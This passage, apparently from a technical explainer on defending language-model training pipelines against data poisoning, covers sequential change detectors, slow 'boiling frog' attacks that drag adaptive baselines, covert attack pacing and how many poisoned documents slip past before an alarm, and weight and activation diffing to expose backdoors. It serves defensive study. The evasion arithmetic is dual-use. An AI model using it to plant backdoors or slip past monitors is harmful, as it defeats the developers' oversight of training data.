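| Delay of a CUSUM tuned to the other shift | 87 hours | 1,490 hours |
| Delay of a test that looks at one hour at a time | 1,600 hours | 6,800 hours |
| Lorden's rough formula, log γ / D | 74 hours | 1,842 hours |

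Adding up evidence over time detects the larger shift much sooner than testing each hour separately, which would take more than two months at the same false alarm rate. The table also shows that a monitor tuned to a shift of 0.5 takes about two months to detect a shift of 0.1, because its total still tends to fall after the change. Tuning for the smaller shift adds much less delay if the actual shift is larger. An operator can also run several monitors with different tunings.

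The formulas leave out how far the total overshoots the threshold, so for a given h both real times are longer than the formulas give. They also assume that the hours are independent, but data from neighbouring hours tends to be similar, and night differs from day. An operator would therefore have to remove the daily pattern and then set h by running the monitor on old, trusted data.

### What the shift looks like for 250 documents

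The size of δ depends on how much of the data is poisoned. The 10 million documents a week in the earlier example arrive at about 60,000 an hour, of which one or two are poisoned. To move the hourly average by even 0.1 of its standard deviation, each poisoned document would have to lie about 16 standard deviations from a normal document, and hardly any attacker would write something so conspicuous.

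If all 250 poisoned documents come from one supplier who delivers 5,000 documents a week, a separate monitor for that supplier averages about 30 documents an hour. Each poisoned document needs to lie only 1.8 standard deviations from normal to produce a shift of 0.5. The alarm would come after about two days, when roughly 70 of the 250 had arrived. This assumes that documents vary independently, but a supplier's documents often cover the same events, which makes the hourly average noisier and the poison harder to see.

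Separate monitors also multiply the false alarms. With 1,000 suppliers and a γ of 10,000 hours for each, one of the monitors raises a false alarm about every ten hours. To get back to one every 14 months overall, each monitor needs a γ of 10 million hours. The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so this thousandfold increase roughly doubles the delay, from 49 hours to about 104, as long as the shift is large enough to detect.

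### Tests that stay valid under continual checking

CUSUM needs the data's distribution both before and after an attack. An operator can estimate the first from past data, but nobody knows the second in advance. Ordinary statistical tests are no substitute, because their guarantees cover only a single look at the data. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated every hour on fresh clean data, has about a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a day.

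Recent work replaces the one-time test with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the data hasn't changed. One can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the data has changed, at odds that are fair or worse if it hasn't. If the data hasn't changed, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. An operator can therefore check the wealth as often as they like and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

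A conformal martingale is a betting scheme that does without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The monitor keeps a reference set of normal scores and computes p_t, the share of them that lie at or below the new score. If nothing has changed, p_t is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A simple bet on high scores multiplies the wealth M as follows:

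M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + η(p_t − ½))

With η = 1, a score above 90% of the reference set multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a score above only 10% multiplies it by 0.6. On clean data, the gains and losses roughly cancel in expectation. After an upward shift in the scores, the gains outweigh the losses and the wealth grows.

In the classical version, every new score joins the reference set, so after a change the new scores soon make later ones look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out. A fixed reference set avoids this, but it is only a sample, and a bettor could profit from its chance peculiarities even when nothing has changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method that takes a small deduction from every bet to cover that error.

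The tax worsens a problem that CUSUM solves with its reset. A gambler who bets throughout a long quiet period loses money and has to win it back after the change. Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, who hold cash until then. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the second case, the new method caught 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier method needed 245 to catch as many. On a stream of photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images with the new method and 245 with the earlier one.

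These tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than a long average time between false alarms. Liu and colleagues prove that under this guarantee, the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the detector is given both the pre-change and post-change distributions. An operator who expects to run a monitor for years and can tolerate occasional false alarms would probably do better to control γ, the average time between them.

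γ is only an average, so a monitor that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 20,000 hours also has a γ of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows how to rule this out. An e-detector is a running total whose average on clean data is at most the number of observations so far, even if the operator decides when to stop by looking at the data. If the monitor raises an alarm when this total reaches γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/γ, which is 1.7% for the first week of the hourly example. CUSUM meets this bound if the operator sets h to log γ, or 9.21. The delay then rises from 49 to about 66 hours for a shift of 0.5, and from 605 to about 1,640 hours for a shift of 0.1.

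Distribution-free tests can in principle be as fast as CUSUM. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that older conformal methods can have delays that grow with the square root of γ. Their own method achieves Lorden's delay of log γ / D without knowing either distribution. That result holds only in the limit, for changes that come after a long normal period, so it does not establish how fast a particular monitor will be. None of these methods will work if the score fails to separate poisoned documents from clean ones.

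All these guarantees apply only to data that has not changed, and few real streams stay the same for long. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes an e-detector that allows for some variation. It computes the evidence against every distribution the operator counts as normal and uses the smallest result, so it raises an alarm only when none of them fits the data. The operator still has to decide which distributions count as normal, and a monitor with a narrow definition will correctly report many changes unrelated to any attack.

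### Valid drift and adversarial drift

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) call a change valid drift if it comes from the source of the data, as when people's tastes change or a sensor breaks, and adversarial drift if an attacker simulates it by injecting false data. Common drift detectors measure how different the new data is, which doesn't distinguish the two.

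The distinction matters because many systems respond to drift automatically. A typical detector gives two signals. After the first, the system collects recent items in a buffer and trains a new model on them in the background. After the second, stronger signal, it replaces the old model with the new one. Anyone who can trigger these signals can influence what the new model learns.

Korycki and Krawczyk describe two ways to exploit this. In a stable period, injected data can look like a new pattern and trigger a false adaptation, in which the system replaces a working model with one trained on the attacker's data. During a real change, injected data can contradict that change, so the model adapts slowly or not at all. For example, when a fraud filter starts to learn a new kind of fraud, a stream of false records that label the same behaviour harmless could keep the filter from adapting. Making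 the detector less sensitive helps against the first attack but worsens the second.

Injected data can also use up labellers' time. Systems that can't have every item labelled usually ask experts about the most unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can supply many of those. Even if the experts recognise every injected item as false, they have lost hours they needed for examining real changes in the data.

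The damage an attacker can do depends on whether the injected items form a consistent pattern. Isolated corrupted items, such as records with wrong labels, can slow adaptation to a real change but generally won't trigger adaptation to a false one, and an outlier filter may catch them when they are rare. Items that form a consistent false pattern can do both, and outlier filters are little help against them because each item resembles many others.

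To resist both kinds, Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector around a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. A change in the trend of its reconstruction errors signals drift, and two extra mechanisms limit how much suspicious items affect the network's training. They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million items. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the items a wrong label at random, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 items each. As the share of wrong labels rose, the models that relied on standard detectors performed little better than random guessing on many streams, while those using the new detector did not decline sharply.

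The paper's summary score is hard to interpret because its formula measures the share of accuracy lost, but the discussion treats higher values as better. The accuracy curves are more convincing, but the simulated attacker flipped labels at random and never reacted to the detector. The approach also assumes that attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of the stream, while valid drift persists and spreads. An attacker who poisons the stream continuously, at a pace chosen to evade the detector, would violate that assumption.

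Drift alarms alone seem to be poor evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of internet-connected devices, ran a widely used drift detector on the predictions of models under attack. Only a very small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the study warns against treating detected drift as proof of an attack.

### Combining several monitors

An operator can narrow down the cause of a change by running separate monitors side by side for the inputs, for drift in how the inputs relate to the labels, and for the model's performance. In a system with many intake points, the operator can run all three at each point and compare the results across points, since a change that affects only one point probably has a local cause. The operator can also send the combined results to the parts of the system that need them, for example to pause training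 on one source while the rest continue. Combined monitors designed specifically for poisoning are still at an early stage.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two conformal martingales to separate kinds of change. One tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system starts to reweight its reference data to match the new inputs. The other, which raises the alarm, tracks how well the model's predictions fit the labels after that adjustment. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the model already handles well, the system adapts without an alarm. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, adaptation fails and the alarm sounds. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the alarm sounds although the patients' ages haven't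 changed, which points to a change in the relation between age and risk.

This diagnosis helps an operator decide what to repair, but it doesn't show whether someone caused the change deliberately. Wrong labels from an attacker would look much like the new microbe, because in both cases the inputs stay the same and the outcomes change. The table below shows what each monitor would probably register in four situations.

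| Situation | Inputs | Relation of inputs to labels | Accuracy on an older trusted test set, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new topic becomes popular | Change | Stays the same | Stays about the same |
| The right answers really change | Stay the same | Changes | Falls, because the test set is out of date |
| An attacker mislabels ordinary items | Stay the same | Changes | Falls, because the model has learned errors |
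| An attacker plants a backdoor with a rare trigger | Hardly change | Hardly changes | Stays about the same |

The second and third situations look the same on all three monitors, and the fourth may not register on any of them. Telling the second from the third requires information from outside the stream. The most direct way is to have trusted people label a random sample of the new items. If their labels agree with the incoming ones, the change is real. An operator can also check whether unconnected sources show the same change. A real change should usually appear in several of them, although an attacker who posts on many websites can imitate that.

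### Does a sudden change point to an attack?

NSA guidance offers a simpler rule. A slow change in performance is more likely to be drift, while one that is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" is more likely to be an attack on the model. The guidance explains that attackers often want quick and significant results. The rule may well influence practice, because CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators to adopt the guidance's recommendations.

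The rule fits some attacks, such as the rapid corruption of the chatbot Tay, and a sudden burst of false data calls for a quick investigation. But people are most likely to notice sudden attacks, so these are probably overrepresented among known incidents.

Ordinary changes are often abrupt too. The guidance's first example of drift is a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which multiplies every value by 1.6 overnight. Another example is a merger that changes who needs access to which files, and that could also happen in a day. Korycki and Krawczyk list sudden change as a standard type of valid drift, and three of their six artificial streams contained it.

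The other half of the rule is even weaker, because an attacker can poison the data gradually. Souly and colleagues found that spreading poisoned examples across training hardly affected how well a backdoor worked. A backdoor may also cause no change in measured performance, in which case the rule can't be applied. A sudden change is evidence of poisoning only to the extent that attacks are sudden more often than ordinary changes are, and the guidance cites no figures for either.

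The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. An operator who mistakes a unit conversion for an attack loses some time, which can add up if it happens often. If the operator instead mistakes a slow attack for drift, they may follow the guidance's advice for drift and retrain regularly on the latest data, which would put the poison into the model. The guidance also recommends filtering data before every round of training, which would reduce this risk if the filters could recognise the poison.

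A safer practice is to keep the data behind any unexplained change, fast or slow, out of training until someone finds the cause. An engineer can often confirm a change of units within minutes from the data pipeline's records. It is much harder to explain why thousands of anonymous commenters have gradually come to prefer one carmaker over another, and the developer may have to decide whether to train on their comments without knowing why.

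## Slow poisoning and monitors that learn the wrong normal

A patient attacker can get past a monitor in two ways. One is to change the data so little that even a monitor with a fixed baseline needs months to distinguish the change from random variation. The other is to gradually shift the baseline of a monitor that keeps updating it with the data it accepts, until poison that would once have raised an alarm looks normal.

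### A change too small to notice soon

CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the time to false alarm, as long as the size of the shift stays the same. Ramtin and colleagues studied an attacker who knows γ and chooses the shift to suit it. An operator who wants fewer false alarms sets a larger γ, and the attacker responds with a smaller shift. The delay then depends on γD, where D is again the evidence that one hour of changed data supplies on average:

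- If γD grows without limit, the delay is about log(γD)/D.
- If γD settles at a constant y, the delay is about γ · G(y)/y.
- If γD shrinks to zero, the delay is about γ.

G(y) equals e^−h + h − 1, where h is the alarm threshold that solves e^h − h − 1 = y. The fraction G(y)/y lies between 0 and 1. In the second and third cases, the delay is proportional to γ, and Ramtin and colleagues call such an attacker covert.

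In the hourly example, γ is 10,000 hours. If the attacker sets D to 1/γ, or 0.0001, the hourly average shifts by only 0.014 standard deviations. Then y is 1, h is 1.15 and G(1) is 0.464, so the average delay is about 4,640 hours, which is more than six months and nearly half the time to false alarm. Lorden's rough formula, log γ / D, would give an impossible 92,000 hours, because the monitor would have raised several false alarms by then.

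This happens because the attack supplies so little evidence. With D at 1/γ, the evidence adds up to only 1 over 10,000 hours, whereas the monitor tuned to a shift of 0.5 raises an alarm only when its total reaches 7.14. If the attacker makes the shift even smaller, the eventual alarm is practically a false alarm that coincides with an attack.

### How much gets in before the alarm

A tiny shift also does little harm per hour, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean the attacker has succeeded. Ramtin and colleagues therefore multiply the delay by a measure of the harm done per hour. If that measure is the square root of D, the product is proportional to the total shift in the data before the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) does the same calculation for a stream that the monitor observes continuously,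 where the formulas are exact. In both versions, the total is largest when the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, and this maximum grows in proportion to √γ. An operator who makes false alarms four times rarer therefore doubles the harm a well-informed attacker can do before the alarm.

The table applies the formulas to the supplier from the earlier example, who delivers 5,000 documents a week. Each poisoned document lies 1.8 standard deviations from normal.

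| Shift in the hourly average | Average delay | Delay × shift | Poisoned documents before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 hours | 25 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 605 hours | 61 | 184 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 hours | 77 | 234 |
| 0.014 (D = 1/γ) | 4,640 hours | 66 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 hours | 9 | 28 |

An attacker who slows down can plant roughly three times as many documents, 234 instead of 75, but slowing down further reduces the number again. At any pace, the average stays below the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which is fairly reassuring for a monitor with a fixed baseline.

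This result depends on favourable assumptions. The formulas give the delay for a CUSUM tuned to exactly the shift the attacker chose. A monitor tuned to a shift of 0.5 would let in more than 500 documents at the pace in the third row. If each poisoned document lay only 0.5 standard deviations from normal, the ceiling would be about 840 even with perfect tuning. With 1,000 suppliers, each monitor needs a γ of 10 million hours, as before. At that setting, a supplier could deliver 250 poisoned documents in about twelve days before the alarm went off, on average. A supplier who took a year could deliver about 1,150.

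Whether the total is the right measure of harm depends on how the developer trains. If each new version starts from scratch on all the data so far, a document planted a year ago counts as much as one planted yesterday. If the developer keeps training the same model, later clean data may weaken the early poison, as it slowly did with the German backdoor in Pythia. A very slow attacker would then lose part of the poison's effect while waiting.

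### How an attacker moves the baseline

So far the baseline has been fixed, but many monitors update theirs because honest data changes. They usually learn from anything that didn't raise an alarm, so an attacker can submit items that fall just short of raising one. These items don't need to harm the model themselves, only to shift the baseline so that later poison looks normal.

Security researchers studied this problem well before language models. In 2009, Rubinstein and others examined a detector that looked for unusual traffic on a large computer network. It used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which traffic varied, and treated variation along them as normal. An attacker who planned to flood the network could first add junk traffic, increasing it a little with each retraining. The detector would come to treat the resulting variation as normal and miss the flood.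 This gradual poisoning is known as a boiling frog attack.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data an attacker needs against a simpler detector. It keeps the average c of the data it has accepted and flags any item farther than a radius r from c. The radius stays fixed, since a radius that adapted would give the attacker something else to manipulate. When the detector accepts an item x, it updates the average:

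c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the size of the detector's memory. The attacker wants to move the average, c, close enough to a target that the target falls within the radius, r. The detector ignores anything outside the radius, so each accepted item can move c by at most r/n. Moving c by D* radii therefore takes at least nD* items.

The attack becomes harder if the detector never forgets. After i poisoned items, the memory holds n + i items, so the next one moves the average by at most r/(n + i). These shrinking steps add up to at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, and the attacker therefore needs

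i ≥ n(e^D* − 1)

With n = 1,000 and a target that requires a move of three radii, that comes to about 19,086 items, compared with 3,000 for the fixed memory. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006. Kloft and Laskov later showed that it disappears once the detector discards old data, which it must do to keep up with a changing stream.

When a monitor forgets one stored item for each new one it learns, dropping the oldest item or a random one gives the attacker much the same linear progress. In simulations, the attacker's progress was also linear when the monitor dropped the item most similar to the new one, even though this keeps the memory varied. Under that rule, progress was faster when the data had more dimensions.

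Unlimited memory helps much less when the target is close. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute and on real exploits, which are requests that take advantage of a flaw in a server's software. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. An attacker would need about 196 poisoned items to make a detector with n = 1,000 and unlimited memory accept the farthest exploit, and 179 if the memory were fixed. Text embeddings also have many dimensions, so acceptable and suspicious documents may be similarly close, though that would need to be measured for each monitor.

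### The pull of honest data

These calculations assume that every new item comes from the attacker. Normally most items are honest, and they pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the expected displacement D_i, measured in radii, follows

D_{i+1} = D_i + (ν − (1 − ν)D_i)/n

The attacker's push is always the same, but the pull of the honest data grows with the displacement. The two balance when D equals

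ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the average by at most 0.053 radii, and one with half the data by at most one radius. At 5%, the average completes about 94% of its movement after the detector has taken in 3n items.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one unlimited memory provides, and it held up well on the web requests. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

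The bound assumes that honest data does not drift, meaning that its average stays where the detector's average started. This assumption is awkward because drift is the reason for updating the baseline. If honest data drifts, it pulls the detector along, and the bound no longer limits how far the baseline can end up from its starting point. At best, it limits the baseline's distance from the new average of the honest data, which the operator doesn't know.

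The share ν also depends on which data the monitor covers. The 250 poisoned documents in the weekly example could hardly move a baseline for the whole intake, but a monitor dedicated to one supplier may receive only that supplier's documents. If the supplier is dishonest, ν is 1 and there is no bound. Separate monitors help with detection, but a supplier fully controls a separate baseline that adapts to its data. It seems safer to give each supplier a separate monitor and compare all of them with a baseline that no single supplier can move much.

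### What the defences cost

A longer memory slows an attacker, but it slows adaptation to legitimate changes equally. If a detector holds a million items in memory and never discards any, it needs another million before its average moves halfway to a new normal. If the change is large and sudden, the detector may never adapt, because the new items fall outside the radius and it learns only from items it accepts. It can still follow gradual changes, including those a patient attacker introduces.

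Freezing the baseline removes the problem if the data in it was clean, because new data can't move it and a shift that keeps growing becomes easier to detect. But every legitimate change then keeps triggering alarms until someone rebuilds the baseline. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites earlier work in which drift between two recordings at the same water treatment test plant made a detector trained on the first useless on the second. Rebuilding also gives the attacker an opportunity, because the new baseline has to come from recent data, which may be poisoned.

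An operator can run a frozen baseline beside an adaptive one so that a long series of small updates doesn't go unexamined. Suppose the data rises steadily by 0.1 standard deviations a month and the adaptive baseline is the average of the past four weeks. That average lags by about two weeks, so the data stays only about 0.05 standard deviations above it. Over a year, the data moves 1.2 standard deviations from the frozen baseline. The adaptive monitor can handle daily alarms, while the frozen one measures how far normal has moved in total. When that total passes a set limit, a person has to explain the movement before the adaptive baseline may continue updating.

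Limiting the share of data from any one source sets a maximum ν for each source. With a limit of 5%, a single source could not have moved Kloft and Laskov's detector far enough for even the easiest exploit. Two sources working together could have moved it by 0.11 radii, enough for several exploits. The limit therefore protects only as well as the operator can tell sources apart, which is difficult with anonymous web comments. It also means excluding or down-weighting data from large honest suppliers, so the baseline will be slow to follow a real change that first appears at one of them.

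Kloft and Laskov's own proposal is to stop updating when false positives rise. As the attacker drags the average away, honest items on the far side begin to fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, their pull disappears and the attack speeds up. To catch this, the operator regularly runs the detector on honest data held out from training. If it flags more than a share α of that data, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier baseline. The limit on the expected displacement is then

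(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the earlier 0.053. This version allows for the detector rejecting some honest items, but it still requires the distribution of honest data to be stable over time and symmetric around its average.

On the web traffic, a limit of 0.5% worked for a detector that started with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A much lower limit would have kept updates switched off almost permanently, and a much higher one would have let attacks through. The held-out data has to be both trustworthy and recent, which is difficult because recent data may contain the attacker's items. If the data is old, a baseline that correctly follows a real change will start to flag it, and updates will stop just when they are needed. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate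 the false positive rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. A day is a minor delay for most training pipelines, but the attacks in the table above last much longer than that.

### Mixed results from industrial control systems

The best-studied monitors that retrain on accepted data are probably those for industrial plants. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error means that the readings don't fit the plant's normal behaviour. An attacker who controls a sensor might want to report a low water level so that a tank overflows. They first report slightly false values that raise no alarm and wait for the detector to retrain on them.

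Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found slow poisoning surprisingly hard. They took ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for research and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Poisoning didn't get any of the attacks past the detector at their original strength, but four passed after the researchers weakened them. Simple changes to the detector then stopped all four. Adding two related sensors to the autoencoder's inputs stopped three, presumably because a false water level has to agree with flows and valves that the attacker doesn't control. Lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth, which had been too small to raise an alarm even without poisoning.

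Later in 2020, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai came close to the opposite conclusion. They simulated seven attacks based on the same plant. When the detector examined two successive readings at a time, it learned to accept all seven, after between one and eleven poisoned sequences depending on the attack. Differences between the attacks may explain much of the disagreement. In the first study, many attacks pushed readings far outside the range of the training data. In the second, the researchers applied the attacks' changes to normal readings and rescaled the data. The two results are therefore hard to compare, but the later one does show that autoencoders are not safe in general.

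The defender could still make poisoning harder by lowering the alarm threshold, which forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks impossible. On this dataset, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences also helped, though it slightly reduced accuracy. In a test on artificial signals, one detector learned to accept a large attack after eight poisoned sequences and another, which examined longer stretches, after five. An attacker who had to get past both at once needed 62 poisoned sequences. With unlimited time, the researchers could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals. They consider this unrealistic for a real plant, partly because ordinary drift would overwrite the poison.

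Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* and again found poisoning difficult. A plant's controller reacts to false readings by adjusting the rest of the process, so the attacker has to anticipate its reactions. Documents in a training set have no such connections, so other documents don't contradict a false comment about cars the way a flow reading contradicts a false water level. The resilience of some plant monitors is therefore weak evidence that text monitors would resist poisoning.

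The type of detector also matters a great deal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on data from the same research plant after mixing recorded attacks into the supposedly normal readings. The number of added readings ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean data. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

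Three detectors that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours scored between 0.85 and 0.87 or slightly higher on clean data, but each lost more than 0.64 in its worst case, because a few stored attacks are enough to give a new attack close neighbours. Four detectors that summarise the data as a whole started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81, and lost less than 0.07. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 after 1% poisoned data was added. An operator who picks a monitor by its accuracy on clean data may therefore choose one that is easy to poison.

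Principal component analysis was among the four stable methods, although Rubinstein and others had poisoned a detector of that type in 2009. The two findings are compatible because Ozbek and colleagues mixed in existing attacks all at once, without designing them to mislead any particular detector, whereas Rubinstein and others tailored their traffic to the method. Stability against untargeted contamination is little evidence of how a method would perform against a patient attacker who knows which detector is in use.

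### When failure comes before the alarm

In some systems, the harm can happen faster than any monitor can gather evidence. Hong (2026) tested this in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* with four simulated walking robots. Each had a world model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings, and several detectors for unusual prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a slowly growing error to the robot's velocity readings.

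Each detector had a fairly sharp threshold for how fast errors grew, almost always detecting errors that grew faster and almost never detecting slower ones. The threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings, and a more accurate world model hardly changed it. Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any alarm. At one rate of error growth, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. This was partly because Hopper is unstable, as it fell in about half of the runs even with almost no error.

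Hong also reports that no detector noticed an error that swung back and forth around zero, and concludes that monitors based on prediction error can't detect such changes. The comparison with the growing error isn't quite fair, because that error increased with every step and reached 700 times its initial size by the end of a run, while the swinging one never exceeded its initial setting. Size may therefore explain much of the result. CUSUM also raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without any added error, because the prediction errors were not stable even in normal operation.

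These robots had faulty sensors rather than an attacker, and their world models did not retrain, but the same timing problem applies to poisoning. A model trained every week can absorb the first poisoned documents within days, even if the monitor detects them later. The developer can hold new data back until the monitor has had time to detect poisoning. For the supplier in the table who poisons quickly, two or three days would usually be enough. For the one who sends a poisoned document every ten hours, the average delay is 97 days, and few developers would want to train an assistant on data that is always more than three months old. They could hold back only data from unfamiliar sources for that long, or accept that some slow poison will reach the model and test the trained model for it.

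## Comparing the weights and activations of successive model versions

A developer who suspects that poisoned data got past screening can examine how training changed the model. The difference between the weights before and after an update contains everything the model learned from the update, including any backdoor, even if no one ever types the trigger. Comparing two versions of a model to find what changed is called model diffing, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the training data. It is difficult because the difference may consist of billions of numbers, most of which reflect ordinary learning.

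### The directions in which the weights moved

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduce this difference to a manageable number of directions. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, the model's activations. Two matrices in every layer do the adding. One sits at the end of the attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the other at the end of a block that processes each token separately. For each of these matrices, the method subtracts the old version from the new:

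ΔW = W_new − W_old

Given the same input a, the new matrix adds ΔW·a more to the activations than the old one. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into simple pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …

Each piece responds to one input pattern, v_i, and pushes the activations along one direction, u_i, with strength σ_i. If fine-tuning gave the model a new behavior, one of the strongest pieces probably encodes it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions u_i from each matrix, or 40 per layer and 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.

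While the model is in use, a monitor then computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each of these directions. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor stores the lowest and highest value so far for each direction. If an input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and widens that range to include the new value.

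False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 normal inputs, although the actual rate can fall below 1% sooner.

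The experiments used models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished answering, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges.

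That failure points to a more general weakness in the monitor, which treats everything it has already seen as normal. Even a triggered input that raises an alarm widens the normal range, so a later one that is no more extreme will pass. An operator would have to remove confirmed attacks from the record, much as a monitor of training data should not learn from poisoned examples.

The monitor can catch an attack in progress, but it can't show that a new version is safe before release. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the directions to audit three public models. They ran a million conversations through the models and had another model summarise those with the most extreme values. The summaries suggested that Qwen 2.5 7B's fine-tuning had emphasised emojis, and on 50 suitable prompts the model used them half the time, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. An audit like this can find a backdoor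 only if some of the conversations contain the trigger.

A topic's share of the training data also poorly predicts whether any direction will reflect it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning samples of a third model, OLMo, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the samples, and three directions concerned them.

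### Turning a direction into words

To judge an update before release, a defender has to find out what a direction means without waiting for suitable traffic. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a direction x from anywhere inside the model:

scores = E · norm(x)

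E is the matrix of stored vectors, with one row per token, and norm is the model's final rescaling. Sorting the scores ranks the words. If an update taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would do to x, so its rankings tend to be less reliable for early layers.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, obtain their directions from activations instead of weights. They run both versions on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations h in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

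δ_j = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j)

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifted the activations even on these passages, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers decode the shift with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the shift into a prompt that sets a pattern of repeating words and records which word comes next. They also add the shift to the activations while the model generates text, which exaggerates whatever the model has learned.

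One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, through subliminal learning, which makes some data hard to screen. Its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the shift amplified, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a cat coffee. In this case, comparing model versions revealed a trait that no reader could have found in the training data.

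Minder and colleagues measured how useful the traces are by having an AI agent work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The fine-tuning had taught the models things like false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. The agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models when it had the word lists, the exaggerated answers and five prompts of its own. Without the lists and exaggerated answers, it identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

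However, none of these models had a backdoor with a trigger, and each had trained on data about a single subject. The researchers think the shift is a form of overfitting to that subject. General chat training left little or no readable trace. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could, on average, identify no more than the general subject. The poisoned share in the weekly example is tiny, so its trace would presumably be far fainter.

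### Reviewing an update against its brief

A list of words may show what has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the developer wanted the change. A supplier might redirect a model's web requests because a customer is moving to a new domain or because the supplier wants to steal data, and the weights could look much the same in both cases. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gives the reviewer a brief of a few sentences that states what the update should change. The reviewer then decides whether the update does anything else that affects security.

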